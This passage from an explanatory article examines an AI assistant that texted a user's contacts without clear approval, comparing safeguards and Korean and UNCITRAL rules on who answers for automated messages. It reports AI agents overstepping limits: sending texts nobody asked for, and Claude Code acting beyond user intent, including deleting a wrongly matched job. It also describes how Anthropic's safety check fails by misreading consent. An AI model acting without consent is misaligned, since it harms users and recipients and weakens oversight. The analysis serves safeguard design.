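Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. An AI model did the grading, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode. Even so, the figures make it harder to believe that having a person click "yes" is always safer.

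### Taking a message back

If prompts fail, a user might hope to undo the damage afterwards. How far that is possible depends on the type of message.

SMS has no recall function, so deleting a delivered text removes only the sender's copy. RCS, the newer standard that has replaced SMS in many conversations, can let a sender delete a message for everyone, but only if the apps at both ends support it. When Apple added unsending to iMessage in 2022, it gave senders two minutes to withdraw a message and fifteen to edit one, but recipients with older software kept the original. Rees correctly tells readers who regret an automatic Siri text that they can "sometimes" unsend it.

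A was texting from an Android phone, so iMessage wasn't involved. Neither Asia Business Daily nor AI Scroll reports whether the declaration went out as SMS or RCS. If it was SMS, A couldn't take it back. If it was RCS and both apps allowed deletion, A had a better chance than most people in this position of deleting it before it was read, because A noticed the text at once and the acquaintance was probably asleep.

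Deleting a text after the recipient has read it removes the record, but the recipient will still remember it. The recipient may also have seen it in a notification or taken a screenshot. Deletion can even make things worse, because iMessage shows a note that the sender has withdrawn a message, which will not reassure someone who has already read part of a confession.

Explaining a text can do more good than deleting it, but only for some texts. The declaration was fiction, so its main harm was a false impression, which A could correct with a second text and an apology. The medical draft and the message to a crush presumably concerned real things, and an explanation can't make a manager forget an employee's illness. An assistant that weighs the risk of a text should therefore be more cautious with private facts than with fiction.

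Boyd, by contrast, would have had to withdraw hundreds of messages while more were going out. Recall works one message at a time, and an agent can send messages much faster than a person can recall them.

### What other safeguards would have done

The table applies five remedies to the declaration and to Boyd's messages. Both columns assume that ordinary program code enforces each remedy, so the model can't skip it.

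| Remedy | The declaration of illegal entry | Boyd's messages | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about risky texts | A would probably have got a prompt, as A did anyway | Prompts for the random contacts, and for his wife if the software counted messages | An occasional extra tap |
| Hold each text for 30 seconds, with an undo button | Would probably have stopped it | Would have stopped many of them if he was watching | Every text leaves a little late |
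| Send only to recipients the user has approved | Would have stopped it, unless A had approved the acquaintance | Would have spared the random contacts, but probably not his wife | The user has to add each new person |
| Hold texts until morning | Would have given A time to delete it | Unclear, because the article gives no times | Urgent texts at night need an exception |
| Keep sending off until the user turns it on | Would have stopped it if A had never turned it on | No help, because he had granted access himself | One visit to the settings |

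Asking the user to approve only risky texts would reduce prompt fatigue, but it requires a definition of "risky". OpenAI's page on permissions lists sending a message among the actions that may need extra review, along with purchases and deleting files, because such actions can affect others, expose information or be hard to undo. By that standard every text is risky, and the user would be prompted each time. A useful rating would have to distinguish between texts. It could consider who thought of sending the text, how often the user texts this person, and whether the content is sensitive. "Running late" to a spouse, sent at the user's request, would go out without a prompt. The declaration would rate as risky on all three factors.

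Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code is a tested example of such a rating, though it rates commands. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, a fast filter checks the rest, and a slower model reasons about whatever the filter flags. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. Adding the slower model reduced that rate to 0.4 percent. But the complete system also let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

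In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly flagged the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. This is worrying for texts, where the dispute is entirely about a misread sign of consent. But the check's instructions would have handled A's reply well. Under them, "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order, and anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The instructions also cover guesses about names. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Matching an official in a story to a colleague in the contact list would be much the same mistake.

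The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, so the agent's arguments can't influence the result. A version for texting would have to include some of that prose. If Gemini asks "Shall I send it to Minsu?" and the user answers "yes", the check can't determine what the user approved without reading the question.

Applied to texts, Anthropic's figures would mean that a filter recognises 83 percent of bad texts, and that users refuse 17 percent of the bad texts they see when prompts are rare but only 5 percent when prompts are constant. Asking about every text would then stop 5 percent of bad texts. Asking only about flagged texts would stop about 14 percent (0.83 × 0.17), and leaving every flagged text as an unsent draft would stop 83 percent. The figures come from coding and will be wrong for texts, but the ranking of the three approaches is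 probably right. A filter does more good by holding a text back than by producing another prompt. It also works better as software separate from the model, since Kovalenko and Redchych found that labelling tools as destructive didn't make models more careful with them.

A delay with an undo button is probably the best single remedy for A's case. It would be a poor replacement for approval, but added after approval it gives the user another chance to stop the message. A was awake, looking at the phone and already objecting, so the button would have worked whether A had tapped "send" by accident, the software had misread the question, or the model had sent the text without waiting for an answer. It works for SMS too, because the text doesn't leave the phone until the delay ends. It wouldn't help a user who isn't looking at the device, such as the couple in Portland whose Echo was listening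 from across the room.

A list of approved recipients offers limited protection. OpenAI's "Always allow sending to this chat" amounts to such a list, but messaging anyone not on it only brings up the usual prompt, and A did get a prompt. The list would have helped only if Gemini couldn't text anyone else. Even then, it wouldn't protect the people on it. A user would add a spouse, a manager and close friends first, and those are often the people whose opinion of a strange text matters most. Boyd's wife, for example, would surely have been on his list.

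A night-time limit would have helped A mainly because of the hour, and it would not have stopped the same text at two in the afternoon. Still, few people want an assistant to text a colleague at 5 a.m. on its own initiative, so the limit would inconvenience few users if it applied only to texts the assistant had proposed. Texts the user dictates would have to be exempt, or the limit would block messages from nurses on night shifts and people with family abroad.

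Turning sending off by default would protect people who never wanted an assistant that texts. It isn't known whether A was one of them. The default wouldn't protect people who turn sending on, and it would leave open the question of what they had agreed to. Drivers and blind users, who gain the most from texting by voice, would also have to find the setting first.

Letting an assistant send texts without approval saves a modest amount of time. Someone who sends ten texts a day through an assistant and spends three seconds approving each one loses about three hours a year. Coding agents can lose much more time, because an approval prompt can stop hours of unattended work. Anthropic reports that employees of its business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25 percent more code changes, although keener users may be more likely to adopt it. In late October 2026, the company began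 making the check the default in most of its Claude apps. A text awaiting approval rarely holds up hours of work, and the user is often already looking at the phone.

The least inconvenient arrangement for users would probably depend on whether the user or the assistant initiates the text. If the user names the recipient and asks for a text, the assistant could send it after a short delay with an undo button, and few users would notice much difference. If the assistant initiates the text, it could leave a draft for the user to send, much as Gemini may leave the last step of a payment to the user.

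## Whose message it is and who answers for the harm

No safeguard will stop every wrong text, and someone has to deal with the results of those that get through. The logs could show what caused A's text, which is a question of fact. Whose message it counts as (attribution) and who must make good the harm (liability) are two separate legal questions.

A message can be one person's while someone else answers for the harm it causes. If a secretary sends a company's order to the wrong supplier, the secretary caused the mistake, but the order may still be the company's. The company may then recover its loss from whoever sold it a faulty address list. Gemini is in the secretary's position, but it is software that can't own anything or pay anybody, so legal responsibility has to fall on the people involved.

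A doesn't want to be held responsible for words A never chose to send, and needs records that Google holds. The acquaintance wants to rely on texts from A's number, because people don't usually call to verify a text. Google wants to offer a convenient assistant without being liable for everything its users text.

### The Korean rule on automatic messages

Korea's statute on electronic transactions dates from 1999 and is now called the Framework Act on Electronic Documents and Transactions. Article 7 is titled "Where Originator is Deemed to have Sent Electronic Documents" in the English contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020).

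Under its first paragraph, a declaration of intention counts as the originator's own if the originator's agent sent it or a computer program set up to send electronic documents automatically did. A declaration of intention is a statement meant to have a legal effect, such as an offer or an acceptance.

The rule suits a shop whose server confirms orders at night, since the shop shouldn't be able to back out of an order because no employee read it. Read literally, the rule also covers Gemini texting from A's phone. But Korea modelled the article on a 1996 text by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts trade laws for countries to copy. In the guide to its newer law on automated contracts, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the older texts assumed the parties, or others acting for them, programmed or operated the systems. A didn't program Gemini or hire Google to do so. A Korean court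 could therefore read the rule more narrowly, though it would have to add a limit that isn't in the wording.

The Act defines the "originator" as the person who writes and sends the document. Read literally, this definition suggests that A is not the originator of A's text, since Gemini wrote the declaration. Kim (2021), in *전자문서법 제7조와 표현대리*, an article on Article 7 and apparent authority, calls the definition an obvious drafting error and takes the originator to be the person whose name is on the message.

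The second paragraph covers messages that someone sent without authority. The recipient can treat such a message as the named sender's if the recipient checked it in a way the two had agreed on. Otherwise, the recipient can do so only if the relationship between the actual sender and the named sender gives a justifiable reason to believe that the actual sender was acting on the named sender's wishes.

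The leading cases are about fraud, and they are unfavourable to the people whose names the fraudsters used. In the case Kim criticises, fraudsters on a job site pretended to hire people, collected their identity documents and bank codes, and used them to obtain digital certificates. They then took out online loans in the victims' names. Two lower courts found that the victims owed nothing. In March 2018 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings because the lenders had checked the certificates, even though the fraudsters had obtained them dishonestly.

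The Supreme Court of Korea reasoned similarly in *2024다236754 채무부존재확인* (2025), a judgment about a disputed debt. Someone posing as the plaintiff's daughter obtained a photo of the plaintiff's driving licence, an account password and remote control of the plaintiff's phone, and borrowed 90 million won, roughly 63,000 US dollars. The Court upheld the loan. The bank had checked the licence against a government system, sent one won with a code to an existing account, and verified the phone, the certificate and the plaintiff's credit and insurance records. Under the Court's test, whether the recipient has a justifiable reason depends on whether its checks were adequate for the technology of the time and the kind of transaction.

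Kim objects that the Court, in applying this approach in 2018, ignored the relationship that the statute mentions. Under the Civil Act's rules on apparent authority, people answer for a stranger's act only if they helped create the impression that the stranger could act for them. A swindler who steals a password has no such relationship with the victim. Kim seems to be right about the statute's wording.

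Kim's reading could be worse for A than for a fraud victim, because A had a real relationship with Gemini. A had used it and presumably given it SMS permission, which helped create the impression that texts from the phone were A's. A has a stronger argument under the Court's test, because the acquaintance probably checked only the name at the top of the screen. But a court is unlikely to expect a friend to run five identity checks on a text, so A shouldn't rely on that argument either.

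### A made-up declaration and a real purchase

The fictional declaration of illegal entry is the easy case. Since 2012 the Act has covered all electronic documents, not only those used in trade, a change that Kim finds inexplicable. The Act therefore covers private texts. But Article 7 attributes only declarations of intention, and a made-up confession about entering China isn't one, because it contains no offer or promise. A therefore owes the acquaintance no performance and has no contract to cancel. The remaining harm is embarrassment and perhaps the spread of a false belief about A.

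Suppose the acquaintance has offered A a used camera for a million won. A is writing a story about a photographer, Gemini produces the line "I'll take the camera for a million won", and the text goes out after the same startled question. Under the *Civil Act*, in the Ministry of Government Legislation's English version, a declaration to another person takes effect when it reaches that person. The acquaintance has what looks like an ordinary acceptance and may turn away another buyer. Explaining that the line was fiction would have settled the first case, but here it would give the acquaintance a reason to feel cheated.

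Whether A has to buy the camera depends on what happened after the prompt. If A tapped "send" as a joke, Article 107 probably makes the acceptance binding. It holds a person to a declaration they knew they didn't mean, unless the other person also knew or should have known.

If A tapped by accident, the closest rule is Article 109. It lets people withdraw a declaration made under a mistake about an essential element, unless they were grossly negligent. Korea University's *Mistake*, a set of teaching notes on contract law, explains that the mistake must be so serious that a reasonable person who knew the truth wouldn't have agreed. The other side has to prove gross negligence.

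That standard is fairly forgiving. In one case in the notes, a buyer paid a high price for a pot he or she believed was Goryeo celadon, a prized medieval ceramic, without asking where it came from or having an expert examine it. The court didn't consider this gross negligence, and tapping the wrong button before dawn seems no more careless. However, Korea University also cites a ruling that a mistake isn't essential if it did the person who made it no economic harm. If the camera was worth a million won, the acquaintance could argue that A got a fair deal, even though A didn't want a camera.

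According to the notes, courts are more lenient when the other party provoked the mistake and stricter when the mistaken party alone caused it. The rule wasn't written for a case like A's, which fits neither category. The acquaintance did nothing to provoke the mistake, and Google, which isn't a party to the sale, designed the prompt that may have caused it.

The acquaintance's behaviour can matter too. *착오에 대한 민법상 규율의 재구성*, an article on reforming the law of mistake, discusses a November 2014 Supreme Court decision under which even a grossly negligent person can withdraw if the other side knew about the mistake and deliberately left it uncorrected. If the acquaintance guessed that the 5 a.m. text was an error and kept quiet to get the money, the acquaintance could no longer use A's carelessness as a defence.

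If A confirmed nothing, A would first argue that A made no declaration. The acquaintance would answer that the first paragraph of Article 7 makes the automatic message A's. If the court agrees, A can still plead mistake, because the rest of contract law still applies to an attributed message. Kim supports this point by quoting the official guide to the 1996 model law, according to which each country's own law determines the legal effect of an attributed message.

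Responsibility would be easier to assign if a human assistant had sent the messages. Under Article 130 of Korea's Civil Act, a contract that an assistant makes for someone without authority doesn't bind that person unless they approve it afterwards. Under Article 126, it does bind them if the assistant had some authority but exceeded it, and the other side had a justifiable reason to believe the assistant was authorized to make the contract. If the contract was unauthorized and the person doesn't approve it, the assistant may have to perform it or pay damages personally.

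The law firm Shin & Kim's newsletter *자율형 인공지능(에이전틱 AI) 시대, 소프트웨어 산업 대응 방안 모색* (2026) already describes an AI agent as playing the part of a person's "daeriin", the Civil Act's word for a legal representative. The comparison is useful, but it fails when somebody has to pay, because an acquaintance can't collect a million won from Gemini.

If A pays for the camera while knowing about the mistake, Article 145 treats the payment as approval unless A reserves an objection. A should therefore write to the acquaintance at once, also because the acquaintance may still be able to call back the other buyer. If A withdraws successfully, the contract is void from the beginning and each side returns what it received. Article 109 gives the acquaintance no compensation for the lost sale, so an innocent recipient may end up worse off than A.

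### UNCITRAL's rule for unexpected actions

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, is closer to A's situation because it covers systems that don't always produce the same output. But it applies only to forming and performing contracts, so it doesn't cover the fictional declaration.

Under its Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they haven't, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide tells courts to identify that person objectively by looking for the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It doesn't require the user to know about each step. A would probably be that person, although control points partly to Google and A could argue that writing a story isn't using Gemini to buy a camera. The action stays A's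 even if it was unexpected.

Article 8 may still protect A. Under it, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A might well meet the first condition, though the acquaintance could point to Google's warnings that Gemini makes mistakes. The guide says such information is relevant, but that users may not readily understand it.

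The second condition depends on the wording of the text. "I'll take the camera for a million won" looks normal, so the acquaintance could rely on it. If Gemini had accepted the camera in strange, archaic language, the acquaintance should have suspected something. The rule therefore protects users less against plausible messages than absurd ones, even though plausible messages are more likely to cost them money.

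Article 8 doesn't cover a person's own slips, such as pressing the wrong key. Different rules apply to an accidental tap and a misread question, even when both send the same text to the same phone.

| What happened before the camera text | Korean law | Model law, where a country adopts Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A tapped "send" as a joke | Binding, unless the acquaintance should have seen that it was a joke | No help, since A expected the text |
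| A tapped "send" by accident | A can probably withdraw, unless A was grossly negligent | Article 8 doesn't apply to a person's slip |
| Gemini took A's question for a yes, or didn't wait | Article 7 of the Framework Act may make it A's message, but A can plead mistake | The acquaintance can't rely on it if A had no reason to expect it and the acquaintance should have known |

The United Nations General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024, but the law has no force in a country until that country enacts it, and UNCITRAL marks Article 8 as optional even then. In August 2025, the Supreme Court quoted a passage of Article 7 with the same wording that Kim traces to the 2002 amendment and the 1996 model, so the Court was still using the older approach.

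UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining what a user intended when software acts alone but left it out, so courts will have to decide that case by case. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On that view A has a strong case, because A gave no instruction to buy or send anything. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) mentions model rules for consumers' digital assistants that the European Law Institute adopted in 2025. A is closer to a consumer with an assistant than to a trading company with an ordering system.

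### Who would have to pay

UNCITRAL leaves claims against the company behind the system to other law. In Korea, the most obvious candidate would be product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. But the Product Liability Act covers manufactured movable things, and Article 98 of the Civil Act limits "things" to physical objects, electricity and other natural forces that people can manage. An app that runs partly on Google's servers is hard to fit into that definition. A phone sold with faulty built-in software fits better because the phone is a physical object.

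Even if the Act covered apps, it would do little for A. It compensates people for injury, death and damage to other property, while A's harm is embarrassment or a bill for an unwanted camera.

The Civil Act's general rule on wrongful acts is more promising. Anyone who unlawfully causes harm, intentionally or negligently, must pay compensation, which can cover distress and damage to reputation. A would have to show that Google was negligent, for example because it let a question in the chat trigger a text, and that this negligence caused the harm. But for one embarrassing message, a lawyer would cost more than A could hope to win.

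A also has a contract with Google through the terms of service. Such terms often limit what a company has to pay, but Korean law on standard terms voids any clause that excludes a company's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence, so the terms can't remove Google's liability altogether. They also can't limit the acquaintance's claims, because the acquaintance didn't agree to them by receiving a text.

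### The AI Basic Act and the data protection law

Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026, around the time the complaints appeared. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-impact" systems in listed fields such as health care, hiring and loan decisions. Texting contacts isn't on that list. Companies that offer generative AI must also label its output and tell users in advance that they are using it.

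That is a duty to inform, but it was the recipient who needed to be told, since A already knew that Gemini was an AI. It is less clear whether a text that leaves the app must carry its own label. A line such as "Sent with Gemini", like the one Siri can add, would have given the acquaintance a reason to doubt that A wrote the declaration. In the camera example, it would also make it harder for the acquaintance to claim that nothing looked unusual.

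The Personal Information Protection Act is probably more useful to A. It lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. A's chat with Gemini should largely qualify, and the record of the tap or reply may too, so A could seek the decisive evidence without suing. If a company breaks the Act and causes harm, it has to prove that it wasn't at fault, which reverses the usual burden of proof. But A would first have to identify a breach, and an unwanted text that A's own assistant sent from A's own phone isn't obviously one.

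The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the Act, has objected to Google's defaults before. In September 2022 it fined the company 69.2 billion won over its handling of data for personalised advertising. Google had put the relevant settings behind a "more options" link and preset them to "agree". The Commission's reasoning would apply fairly well to an assistant that can text people by default, although consent to advertising differs from consent to a text.

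The science ministry has been interested in AI agents mainly as an industry. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry met experts on March 13, 2026 to discuss how software companies and their workforce should respond to agents. The experts' examples included a three-year software project that took 40 days with agents.

### Dividing the responsibility

The main argument for holding A responsible is that A chose to use an assistant that could text people, and may have answered its prompt. A could also have turned texting off, while the acquaintance could do nothing to prevent the text. If users could disown any message by blaming software, nobody could trust a text, and people who regretted a purchase would have a ready excuse. UNCITRAL's starting principle for trade is also that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output.

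The best reply is that this justifies protecting the acquaintance, but not Google, against A. A had more control than the acquaintance but very little compared with Google, since texting was on by default and, by A's account, A answered the prompt by objecting.

The case against Google rests on what the company controls. It wrote the prompt, chose the defaults and decided what counts as a yes. It can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas A can only be more careful next time. In a report on defendants who blame AI, Asia Business Daily quotes the lawyer Junho Kwak as saying that courts still require "objective and scientific evidence". That is sensible in a criminal trial, but a user can't meet that requirement when the evidence is in logs that Google holds.

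Google can also reasonably reply that it can't tell from a text alone whether the sender will regret it, and that most texts sent through Gemini are presumably wanted. If it had to pay for every regretted message, it might withdraw the feature, and blind users would lose more than A did. It has sound reasons for not discussing a private chat with reporters, but they don't stop it from giving A a copy of A's own record.

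The fairest division would let the acquaintance deal only with A, whose number sent the text, and let A recover the loss from Google unless Google can show that A clearly approved the message. Suppose A's withdrawal fails and A has to resell the camera at a loss of 200,000 won. If the log contains a deliberate tap on a screen with the full message and the recipient's name, A bears the loss. If it contains only "Why would you send that?", Google should pay. The case is less clear if A tapped "send" by accident, but sharing the loss would be reasonable if the button was easy to hit by mistake.

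If there is no log, the result should depend on why. A user who deleted the chat after complaining shouldn't benefit from the missing log. If Google never recorded the user's answer, Google should bear the loss, because only Google could have kept that record.
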